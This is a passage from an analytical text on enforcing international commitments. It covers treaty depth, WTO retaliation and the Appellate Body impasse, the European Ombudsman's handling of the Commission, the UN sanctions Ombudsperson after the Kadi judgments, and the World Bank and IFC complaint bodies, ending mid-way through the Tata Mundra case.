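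We therefore learn little from counting breaches unless we also know how demanding the treaty is. Downs and colleagues call this the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and δ is 0.95. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two rounds of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain one larger than 37.19 per cent. Those figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the reasoning applies whenever temptation grows faster than benefit. The punishment has to take from the offender at least as much as it gained by cheating, regardless of how much the victim lost.

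Their evidence is strongest where treaties required little. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, punishment became easier as commitments deepened. States had used authorised sanctions only once under GATT, the WTO's predecessor, but the WTO's founders made authorisation nearly automatic.

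START is an awkward case because it cut the strategic nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaty may be less deep than it looks, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. That is plausible, but one could explain away almost any deep, unenforced treaty by saying its members' wishes had changed.

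Vague wording and a shortage of money cannot explain every breach. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The managerial explanations also fit badly with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution. Its wording is clear, its parties had enough time to comply, and governments with greater political capacity did not comply better.

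The naval treaty also offers the managerial school some support, since the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. More transparency might have helped, though Downs and colleagues think exposing violations matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

Neither side expects a world government to punish states that break agreements. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralised, and they think most of their opponents would agree. The two sides disagree mainly over how much help and persuasion can achieve once an agreement becomes a burden.

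### Whether treaties constrain or select

The orchestra problem also affects studies of whether treaties change behaviour. In 2000 Simmons published a study of Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. It found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

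The political scientist Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments may accept the article only when they already intend to behave as it requires. Using a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured reasons for joining, she found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded that year by comparing members with similar governments outside the arrangement, and still found a difference. Their method matches governments only on measured factors, while von Stein's tries to allow for unmeasured ones but relies on stronger assumptions. Simmons and Hopkins also noted that a treaty can attract willing states and constrain them afterwards.

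Even when only willing governments join a treaty, others learn which governments they can rely on. But the treaty does not change the conduct of governments that stay out, and theirs may be the conduct that most needs to change.

### How the WTO authorises retaliation

In a repeated game, each country decides for itself whether the other has cheated, so two countries that disagree about the facts can end up punishing each other while both believe they are in the right. WTO members have tried to solve this by having a panel decide whether a member has broken the rules and leaving the injured member to impose the punishment.

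A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules must bring a case rather than declare a breach and retaliate on its own authority. If the panel finds a violation, it recommends that the losing member bring its measure into line with the rules. The member must announce its plans within 30 days of the ruling's adoption and, if it cannot comply at once, gets a "reasonable period", which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it still fails to comply, the two sides negotiate over compensation, which is voluntary. After 20 days without a deal, the winner can ask to suspend some of its own obligations, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members grant the request unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse it.

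The retaliation must be temporary and "equivalent" to the harm. If the loser disputes the amount, an arbitrator decides.

The dispute over US duties on Spanish olives shows how long this can take. Fortune (2021) reported in November 2021 that the WTO had ruled against the duties. A review in 2024 found that the United States had still not complied. The EU then asked to retaliate by €31.5 million a year, while the United States considered anything above €6.1 million excessive, according to DeAndreis in *Olive Oil Times*. The arbitrator set the amount at $13.64 million, about €12.7 million. WTO members authorised the retaliation in December 2025, four years after the first ruling (WTO, 2025). Even then, the United States argued that the EU could retaliate only through trade related to Spain.

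Everyone could see the duties from the start, but a slow procedure has the same effect as a large k in the formula, because the offender keeps its gains while the case runs. The limit on the amount of retaliation makes this worse, because the WTO ties it to the victim's loss, whereas Downs and colleagues' condition is that punishment should outweigh the offender's gain. If protecting an industry is worth more to a government than it loses from retaliation, it can accept the retaliation and keep the duty.

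Lawyers disagree about the purpose of WTO retaliation. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO adjudicators treat inducing compliance as its general purpose, but usually give priority to restoring the balance between the two sides when they set the amount. Spamann, in *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, argues that the idea of rebalancing is mistaken.

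Retaliation also costs the country that uses it, because its own consumers and manufacturers pay more for imports. The EU can bear that and still hurt American exporters, but a small country may hurt mainly itself. The rules partly address this by letting a member retaliate in another sector, or under another agreement, if retaliating in the same one would be impracticable or ineffective. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua and Barbuda, which had won a case about online gambling, to suspend US intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Even large economies may prefer not to retaliate. In July 2026 the EU indefinitely extended the suspension of a separate set of countermeasures against the United States, citing stability in transatlantic trade, according to the European Commission's *EU extends suspension of EU rebalancing measures against the United States* (2026).

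Members that have not complied must keep submitting written progress reports. In 2000, the United States lost a case over a copyright exemption that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. By July 2026, the dispute was still open and the US status report had reached its 247th addendum. The EU's report in a dispute over its approval of genetically modified crops, also still open, had reached its 210th.

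### After the Appellate Body lost its quorum

A WTO member that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. The United States blocked new appointments, arguing that the body had exceeded its mandate, and since 11 December 2019 it has had too few members to hear new appeals. The losing country can still file an appeal, and the panel's ruling cannot take effect while that appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and it stops the case before the winner can obtain permission to retaliate.

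Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's director of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. The EU has given itself a legal power to retaliate against countries that use the tactic, but it has also appealed while no Appellate Body was sitting. WTO's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* records that the EU appealed a ruling on its steel duties in November 2025, in a case brought by Indonesia.

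At a meeting in February 2026, the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in a case brought by China, and for the 95th time blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears such appeals (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By September it had blocked them 100 times (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The proposal to fill the seats is supported by 130 members, but the WTO decides this by consensus.

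In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body. Its members promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the result. Cambodia became the 62nd participant in September 2026, bringing the MPIA's coverage to over 60 per cent of world trade (McLoone, 2026, *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*), but the United States has not joined.

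At least one government has fully corrected a violation under the arrangement. In 2018, Colombia imposed duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. A panel and then MPIA arbitrators ruled against it in 2022, and a second panel found in October 2025 that its first attempt to comply was inadequate. Colombia said it disagreed with the findings but would follow them. It removed the duties in March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU celebrates trade victory as Colombia lifts frozen fry import duties*. The affected exports were worth only about €19.3 million a year, so the case is weak evidence of what a government would do if a ruling threatened a major industry. Von Stein's objection also applies, because countries that join the MPIA were already willing to accept binding appeals.

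Members still use the older system. They launched 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a myth that the system no longer worked. Her claim has some support. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But those figures leave out any governments that never complained because they expected the loser to block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

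Talks on repairing the system have stalled. The EU said in July 2026 that conditions were still not right for resuming them, and the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision on reform, according to *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026).

On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a WTO panel on new US tariffs, which reach 37.5 per cent on some goods. The tariffs cover about 23 per cent of Brazil's exports to the United States, or $9.3 billion a year at 2024 levels, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). The White House imposed them under a US law that allows trade penalties without WTO approval. A member can block only the first request, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again on 17 December. If Brazil then wins, the United States can appeal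 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

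## How an ombudsman corrects conduct by recommendation

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about the European Union's institutions and agencies, most often the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can only make proposals and has no threat to back them up, whereas a country that wins a WTO case can threaten to raise tariffs. The institutions and agencies still accept most of its proposals.

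Teresa Anjinho succeeded Emily O'Reilly as European Ombudsman in February 2025. The Ombudsman looks for maladministration, which in practice includes long delays, unjustified secrecy, and institutions ignoring their own rules.

### From complaint to closing decision

The European Parliament's *Statute of the European Ombudsman* (2021) sets out the procedure. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in the EU, can complain within two years of learning the facts, but they must first raise the problem with the institution. At that stage the institution can fix the problem without outside scrutiny, and the only pressure on it is the chance that the person will persist. The Ombudsman must reject complaints about companies or national governments, and must drop a case if a court is dealing with the same facts.

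The Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint, especially into serious or recurring problems. An institution cannot end such an inquiry by satisfying a single complainant. In 2025 Anjinho criticised the Commission over its case against Spain about airport noise, which it had opened in 2016 and then left untouched for about three years. On 3 December 2026 she began a wider inquiry into how the Commission handles complaints about breaches of EU law, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026).

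Once an inquiry opens, the institution has to account for a file that its managers may not have looked at for months. It must give the Ombudsman any information she asks for, and its officials must answer her questions on the institution's behalf. Classified documents are subject to extra conditions. If an institution doesn't cooperate, she may tell the European Parliament, which "shall act accordingly", though the phrase doesn't specify how. Access to the files puts pressure on the institution because it can no longer rely on its own description of them.

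If something has gone wrong but looks easy to fix, the Ombudsman proposes a solution. She can close the case once the complainant and the institution both accept it. The institution has a good reason to accept, since doing so avoids a formal finding against it.

Otherwise the ombudsman can find maladministration and make a recommendation. The institution then has three months to send a detailed opinion, or five if she grants an extension. It may refuse to follow the recommendation, but it has to defend the refusal in writing, knowing that she will answer its arguments in public.

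The closing decision records what the institution agreed to, or confirms the maladministration if it agreed to nothing. It may also suggest improvements. After that, the institution faces little further consequence except embarrassment. The Ombudsman assesses compliance in an annual report to Parliament and can also send Parliament a special report on a case of wider importance.

Parliament almost unanimously backed one special report on the Commission's slowness in handling requests for documents, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026). When people asked the Commission to review an initial decision on access, it missed the legal deadline in 85 per cent of cases. Long delays continued after the vote, and the Ombudsman was still handling complaints about them in 2025.

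### Why a correction can replace a punishment

Mulgan's rectification can complete the process without any punishment, but an institution still needs a reason to correct itself. The European procedure provides several.

An ombudsman can secure a remedy early, while it is still useful. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* describes a subcontractor who worked on an EU investment programme until October 2024 and had still not been paid when he complained in May 2025. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission apologised and paid the main contractor what it owed, with interest, and the contractor paid him.

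The institution also has to admit very little. In an earlier case, the Commission recovered about €100,000 from a German company after auditing a project in Namibia. During the ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission approached the company and the Namibian authorities, who accepted part of the financial responsibility. The Commission then repaid nearly all the money without anyone having to establish that the audit was wrong.

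Settling is also usually less of a burden than arguing. A public quarrel takes up the time of lawyers and senior officials, and may end with a published finding that the institution behaved badly. An institution therefore tends to settle when the remedy would be less of a burden than the quarrel. This works well for a forgotten invoice or an overcautious refusal to release a document, but badly when the institution acted deliberately and wants to continue, because the remedy then means giving up something it values.

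When an institution settles by correcting its conduct before the Ombudsman makes a finding, the complainant gets a remedy but other people get no ruling to rely on. Settlements also deter weakly, as with the pensions office that only ever repays what it owes. The Ombudsman's office believes that the prospect of an inquiry deters maladministration. That seems plausible, but nobody can count the bad decisions it has prevented.

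### What the acceptance rates measure

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The annual total was between 2,166 and 2,392 from 2021 to 2024, and the office attributes part of the increase to AI tools that direct people to it. Of the 2025 complaints, 2,249 fell outside its mandate. The office opened 492 inquiries, up from 415 in 2024.

The office also closed 405 inquiries in 2025, taking five months on average. In 63 per cent of them, the institution settled the matter or the two sides reached at least a partial solution. The office found maladministration in 4.2 per cent, down from 8 per cent the year before. The totals don't show whether institutions behaved better or the office's growing preference for dialogue resolved more cases before a finding became necessary.

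The same annual report gives acceptance rates of 89 per cent for proposed solutions and 78 per cent for suggestions. These rates cover cases the office closed in 2024, because institutions have up to six months to respond to suggestions. For cases closed in 2019, the European Ombudsman's *Putting it Right?* (2020) also gives a separate rate for formal recommendations.

| Type of proposal | Accepted, cases closed in 2019 | Accepted, cases closed in 2024 |
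|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 6 of 10 (60%) | 89% |
| Suggestions for improvement | 77 of 83 (93%) | 78% |
| Formal recommendations | 10 of 25 (40%) | No separate rate |
| All proposals | 93 of 118 (79%) | 72% |

The newer report gives no separate rate for recommendations, but that rate must have been lower than the overall rate of 72 per cent. The overall rate is an average across the three types of proposal, weighted by how many of each the office made, and solutions and suggestions both had rates above 72 per cent.

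The overall acceptance rate mostly reflects suggestions. Without them, institutions accepted 16 of 35 proposals in the 2019 cases, or 46 per cent. The Commission's rate falls even further, from 75 per cent of all proposals to 5 of 18 without suggestions, including 3 of 13 recommendations. A single inquiry can also change the totals a lot. One inquiry, into Commission staff who move to or from the private sector, produced 25 of the 83 suggestions, of which the Commission accepted 21.

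The office thinks institutions accept its recommendations less often because positions have hardened by the time it makes them. Institutions also settle the easy cases early, so these never enter the acceptance rate. In 2019 they settled 178 cases before the office had proposed anything. The recommendations come from the disputes left over, so the 40 per cent acceptance rate may understate the office's influence.

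But the office chooses what to ask for, which could bias the acceptance rate upwards. An ombudsman who wants a good record can ask for things the institution was already willing to do. Downs and colleagues found the same problem with treaties, where high compliance may only mean that the treaty demands little. Frontex, the EU's border agency, accepted a recommendation to put general information on its website in all the EU's official languages. That counts as one acceptance, as would agreeing to rebuild a whole system of environmental permits. The published rates cannot show whether the office deliberately asks for less.

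An institution may accept a recommendation without acting on it, or reject one and later adopt it. The Commission, for example, at first rejected a recommendation to create a specific procedure for appointing its secretary-general, its highest civil servant, but introduced one in late 2019. A better measure than acceptance would record how much each proposal demanded and what the institution had done a few years later.

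### A refusal: the report on X

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create each year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They send the results to the Commission, which can fine them for breaking the law. They must also publish the results no later than three months after an independent audit, though they may remove confidential information.

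X, formerly Twitter, submitted its first report in September 2023. A journalist asked the Commission for a copy twelve days later. The Commission refused that November and again, on review, in June 2024. By then it was formally investigating X, partly because of the report's contents.

The Commission relied on a "general presumption" of non-disclosure instead of checking which parts of the report it could release. EU courts let institutions presume, without examining each document, that releasing certain kinds of file, such as those on company mergers, would do harm. The journalist complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024, and the Ombudsman's staff read the full report. That November, the office told the Commission that the presumption did not apply. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports, whereas the merger rules keep outsiders from seeing the files.

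X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed. The journalist objected that key parts were missing. A year later, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* formally found maladministration. Anjinho asked the Commission to examine the report itself, including the passages X had blacked out, release as much as possible, and give specific reasons for withholding the rest.

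The Commission rejected the recommendation. It argued that releasing a report before the platform had published it would take away the platform's right to redact it. It said that consulting the platform first would not solve this, because if the platform did not reply, the Commission would have to judge sensitive material itself and risk a lawsuit. It also classed the interest in checking whether platforms obey the law as private.

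The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) answers each point. If a company's possible silence justified withholding a document, no institution could ever release one written by an outsider. The law on access to documents already requires institutions to make their own assessment, whatever the company says. The risks of a very large platform, which can include sexual violence and identity theft, are not a private matter. Anjinho closed the case on 7 May 2026 by confirming the maladministration. The journalist still had only the version that X had chosen to publish, more than two and a half years after his request.

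The Commission had explained itself several times, and the Ombudsman had questioned it, seen the evidence and reached a clear judgement, but the Commission faced no consequence. Agreeing would have affected more than this one document, because the Commission was using the same presumption for its investigation files on other platforms. The refusal also weakened a second accountability relationship, in which X must report to the Commission. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether X assessed its risks properly or whether the Commission is supervising it well.

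### A promise: urgent law-making

The Commission was more accommodating when Anjinho criticised how it had prepared urgent legislation on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling. It had skipped impact assessments and public consultations. Its Better Regulation rules allow this in urgent cases but do not define urgency. It gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft sustainability proposal.

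In November 2025 Anjinho found that these and other shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. She recommended that the Commission define urgency, record and explain every exemption from the normal rules, and create a procedure that would keep urgent law-making open and based on evidence.

In February 2026 the Commission agreed in its reply to record exemptions and explain them publicly, and to consult at least some of the people affected. In April it listed the factors that could make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". A determined government could probably fit almost any proposal under that heading.

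The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) calls the Commission's reply constructive overall but identifies several gaps. The promise to keep records seemed to cover only exemptions that departments request, but in the three cases the requests had come from the top of the Commission. The Commission also promised to publish its evidence within three months of making a proposal, but its rules already required that, and Parliament and the member states may have nearly finished with an urgent law by then. Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026 without a further inquiry and said she would judge the new rules once the Commission had applied them.

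The Ombudsman has kept raising the issue with politicians, presenting her findings to Dutch members of parliament in The Hague, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, and to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in September. Environmental campaigners doubt that the Commission has conceded much. The EEB's *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) argues that the April document gives the Commission more discretion than before. By late August the Commission was still revising the rules, and the EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* (2026) repeated the complaint that the criteria for urgency were too loose.

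The Commission could agree to these recommendations fairly easily. They concerned future proposals, so it did not have to withdraw any of the old ones, and it still insisted that those had all been urgent. In the X case, it would have had to examine a particular document and probably release some of it, and anyone could have checked whether it had. The law-making case may eventually count as a success in the acceptance rate and the X case as a failure, even if the Commission prepares its next urgent law in much the same way as the last.

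### What stands behind the office

The European Ombudsman has far more support than an international ombudsman could expect. Parliament elects her, hears her evidence and can take up her findings with the Commission. EU law requires institutions to give her access to their files and sets many of the standards she applies. In the X case, she and the Commission disagreed over how to interpret the law on access to documents, but both accepted that it bound the Commission.

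Courts can also enforce some of the same rights, but a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend the deadline for suing, so someone who complains first may find it too late to go to court. Courts elsewhere sometimes strengthen a watchdog directly. *From Learning to Lawyering* (Collinson, 2025) discusses immigration cases in which British courts attached legal consequences to findings that the watchdogs could not enforce. It also describes the limits of this approach and suggests giving more watchdogs the power to start litigation, which the body monitoring the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit already has.

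Even this much support does not guarantee compliance. By law, the Commission has three months to prepare a draft decision when a company asks to use a particularly dangerous chemical, but it took 14.5 months on average. The Ombudsman found maladministration in 2024, but the Commission's response did not address her recommendation to review its slow internal procedures. Parliament itself accepted neither of the two formal recommendations it received in the cases closed in 2019.

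Access to files and the practice of proposing a solution early and in private seem the easiest parts of the model to copy. Member states could write both into the rules of an international organisation without creating a parliament. Repeated dealings would probably help too. The Commission was the subject of 293 inquiries in 2025, which gives it a reason to stay on workable terms with the office. Two countries that expect to keep trading have a similar reason to honour their agreements. An international ombudsman who dealt with a government once in ten years would have less of this leverage.

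The European office can also do little for people harmed by someone other than the EU. Nobody can complain to it about X, only about how the Commission supervises X. People outside the EU have no right to complain, although the Ombudsman may open an inquiry on her own initiative after hearing from them. They can still benefit from an inquiry. One concerned the European Investment Bank's refusal to release its environmental and social assessment of a project in Nairobi. The bank now says that, for projects outside the EU with major environmental effects, it will publish such assessments before its board decides on financing. But the bank had to answer the Ombudsman's questions because it is an EU body. Complaint bodies at the United Nations and the other development banks have no elected parliament to help them get answers.

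## Complaint bodies at the United Nations and the development banks

The complaint bodies examined here differ mainly in what happens when the recipients of a recommendation or finding do nothing. The UN lists people and organisations linked to ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida, and an independent official's recommendation to remove a name normally takes effect automatically. At the World Bank, managers must propose a remedy and the board must approve it. At the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in companies, managers could respond to a critical finding for years by disagreeing with it.

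### The Kadi judgments

A Security Council committee made up of all fifteen Council members decides who goes on the sanctions list. Every state must then freeze a listed person's assets, bar them from travelling across its borders and stop them obtaining arms. The committee can list someone who hasn't been convicted of a crime. In the early 2000s it also didn't have to show people the evidence against them, and anyone who wanted to come off the list had to persuade all fifteen members.

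The UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list, and Kadi sued. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him and he had no effective way to challenge it. The court reviewed only the EU's own law and claimed no power over the Security Council, but without that law the Security Council's order would have had no effect in the EU.

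In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, which the Charity & Security Network describes as a response to complaints about the lack of due process. At first the Ombudsperson could collect information and set out the arguments but could not make recommendations, and removing a name from the sanctions list still required all fifteen members to agree. The EU had meanwhile frozen Kadi's assets again under a new regulation. Its General Court annulled that regulation too in September 2010, holding that the new office was no substitute for a court. Earlier that year, Britain's Supreme Court had struck down some of the British orders that implemented UN sanctions.

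In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson make recommendations and reversed the rule on what happens after a recommendation to remove a name. The committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case.

No court could compel the Council to do any of this, but courts could stop states from carrying out its decisions. A list that banks in Frankfurt or London may lawfully ignore is much less useful, even to the governments that most want it. Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms only partly capture this form of pressure, because the judges changed the Council's conduct without ever having authority over the Council.

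### How a name comes off the list

After accepting a petition, the Ombudsperson has four months to gather information, which can be extended to six. The Ombudsperson writes to the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing, and the states where the petitioner lives or holds citizenship. Two months of dialogue follow, extendable to four, in which the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, usually in person. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation and later presents it at a meeting.

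If the recommendation is to keep the name, the name stays on the list. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name or a single member has the question referred to the Security Council.

The dates in the United Nations' *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) illustrate the rule. The Ombudsperson sent Lionel Dumont's petition to the committee on 28 December 2023 and presented the report on 23 December 2024. The committee removed Dumont's name 60 days later, on 21 February 2025. In another case the Ombudsperson presented a report on 7 March 2025, and the committee decided the same day to keep the petitioner on the list.

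Under the old rule, each of the fifteen governments could veto a removal by withholding its agreement. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a given removal, all fifteen would accept it only about 21 per cent of the time. Governments influence one another, so the real odds were surely different, but getting fifteen governments to agree is still difficult. The 2011 rule instead requires unanimity to keep the name on the list. The WTO's rule for authorising retaliation works the same way.

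Referral to the Council is the weak point. The sanctions continue while the Council considers the case, and a permanent member could try to veto their removal. But a government that wants to do this must formally raise its objection in the Council and use up some political goodwill over sanctions on one person. Neither override was used under the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, who served until 2015.

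The review is also narrower than an appeal. The Ombudsperson asks whether the information gathered during the review provides a reasonable and credible basis for listing the person now. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then Ombudsperson, explained in the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) that the review does not reassess the committee's original decision. Someone the committee should never have listed can therefore get their money back, but cannot get a ruling that the listing was wrong.

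### Results, and what the office depends on

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions and finished with 111, up from 108 six months earlier. Of those, 105 had gone through the full procedure to a committee decision. The committee granted 72, which took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list, and refused 33. At least one more removal followed in June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

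The success rate of 69 per cent looks very high for a complaint body, but it has fallen. An earlier count by the United Nations (2018) makes it possible to separate the older cases from the newer ones.

| Cases decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2018 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to March 2025 | 15 | 16 | 48% |
| Total | 72 | 33 | 69% |

The most likely explanation is that people with strong cases applied early, including some whom the committee had listed hastily after the attacks of September 2001. But the office may also have become stricter, or states may have supplied better evidence. The totals don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how many of the 72 would have come off the list under the old rule, since the committee sometimes removed names by consensus too.

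The office covers only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists apply through a separate channel called the focal point, and the relevant committee normally has to agree to remove them. Few people on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list apply to the office. It accepted no new petitions between late March and late September 2024, and one in the following six months. Malanjum suspected that many listed people did not know they could apply, and spent part of 2024 publicising the office in South-East Asia.

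The second limit is information, most of which governments hold. In the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply to the Ombudsperson. Some states send only an opinion on whether the name should stay, without evidence. By March 2025 the office had made 22 standing arrangements with states for access to classified material, but it can't force anyone to hand over information.

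A government that keeps quiet may lose, though, because Malanjum thought that once a petitioner has given an explanation, the states that want the listing to continue have to answer it with more than the committee's short published summary of its reasons. Secret evidence from a government is a harder problem, because the petitioner can't rebut what they haven't seen. Since June 2024 petitioners have at least received the Ombudsperson's report, with security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. The public sees nothing, but Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports when the person comes off the list, while accepting that states might then share less.

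The third limit is the office's independence. The Ombudsperson is a consultant on a contract that depends on the UN's budget, and by March 2025 the UN could no longer guarantee funding for longer periods. The UN's cash shortage had also delayed the translation of reports, which delayed the committee's decisions. In one case, Malanjum had to cancel an interview with the petitioner and meetings with the authorities because there was no money for travel. The committee agreed to a two-month extension, and the trip eventually took place.

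These problems could arise even if nobody wanted the office to fail, but some of the pressure on it was more deliberate. Malanjum wrote in 2024 that member states should not try to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards an outcome, which suggests that some had tried. He also objected that the office lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, which administers it, and that nobody protected the independence of its staff when the post of Ombudsperson was empty. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign that October. His predecessor, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, had also resigned after criticising the office's lack of institutional independence.

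The office is still operating, and the United Nations (2026) lists a further report on its work up to July 2026. Its mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, so the governments whose decisions it reviews will soon have to decide whether to renew that mandate.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. The reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people, many of them from tribal communities. After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an independent review led by the former UN official Bradford Morse. In 1992 the review found that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project. The Bank continued to support the project for some months. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of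 the loan and then built the dam without the Bank.

The Bank's board created the Inspection Panel that September. The Morse review had shown that the Bank's managers could not be relied on to report their own failures, and members of the US Congress were threatening to withhold money from the Bank unless it set up a permanent body. The Ombudsperson likewise gained stronger powers after a threat from courts.

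Two or more people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the Panel to investigate. They must claim that the harm results from the Bank's failure to follow its own policies, and must have raised the problem with the Bank's staff first. The Bank's managers reply, and the Panel checks whether the request is eligible and then recommends for or against an investigation.

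The board has to authorise the investigation. In the 1990s it often refused, partly because directors from borrowing countries saw investigations as an attack on their governments and managers avoided them by promising improvements. In 1999 the board agreed to authorise any investigation the Panel recommended, without debating the merits, unless the technical conditions for eligibility were in dispute. This also changed a default, but only for investigations and not for remedies.

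The Panel reports on whether the Bank followed its policies and whether people suffered harm as a result, but it doesn't prescribe a remedy. The managers responsible for any failures have six weeks to respond with a plan of action, and the board decides whether to approve it. The complainants can't vote on the plan or appeal it. The Panel also has no authority over the borrowing government, which is often the only party able to return land or rebuild houses.

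In its first thirty years the Panel received more than 150 requests and fully investigated fewer than a third of them. The results for complainants depended heavily on how much the borrower still wanted from the Bank.

Cambodia is probably the best example of success. Families living around Boeung Kak lake in Phnom Penh complained in 2009 that a Bank-funded land-titling project had left them out, and that the city was evicting them to make way for a developer. The Panel found that the Bank had failed to follow its policies. The government was not interested in the Bank's offers of help, so the Bank stopped making new loans to Cambodia, and said so publicly in August 2011. Within days the prime minister granted 12.44 hectares to the families who remained, though most of the roughly 4,000 families had already gone.

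China is the opposite case. In 2000 the Panel criticised a Bank project to resettle poor farmers in Qinghai, in an area that Tibetans regard as theirs. When the board would not accept the managers' proposed response without changes, China withdrew its funding request and said it would pay for the resettlement itself. The Bank avoided financing a project that broke its rules but, as in India, lost whatever influence it had over how the people affected were treated.

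The board revised the system in 2020. People can now complain up to 15 months after a loan closes, whereas previously the Panel had to turn them away once the Bank had paid out nearly all the money. Complainants and borrowers can also try mediation before an investigation starts. In some cases, the Panel can check whether managers have carried out their plan, though the board still decides on the plan.

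### Tata Mundra and the IFC's ombudsman

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) lends to companies, so a company stands between it and the people affected. Its complaint body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), dates from 1999 and also covers the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer. The CAO can mediate between a community and a company if both are willing. If they aren't, it can investigate only whether the IFC followed its own environmental and social rules, so a company can cause a lot of harm without any finding against it.

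In 2008 the IFC approved a $450 million loan towards a coal-fired power plant that a subsidiary of Tata Power was building near Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. The loan agreement required the company to meet the IFC's environmental and social standards. In June 2011 an association of local fishworkers complained to the CAO. Among other things, they said that the plant's cooling system would damage the fishery and that the company had cut them off from their fishing grounds.

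The CAO published its findings in October 2013, more than two years later, when the plant was already operating. It found that the IFC had not made sure that the company consulted the fishing families properly or assessed how the plant would affect them. Many of these families live on the shore for only part of the year, which had made it easy to treat them as if they did not live there.

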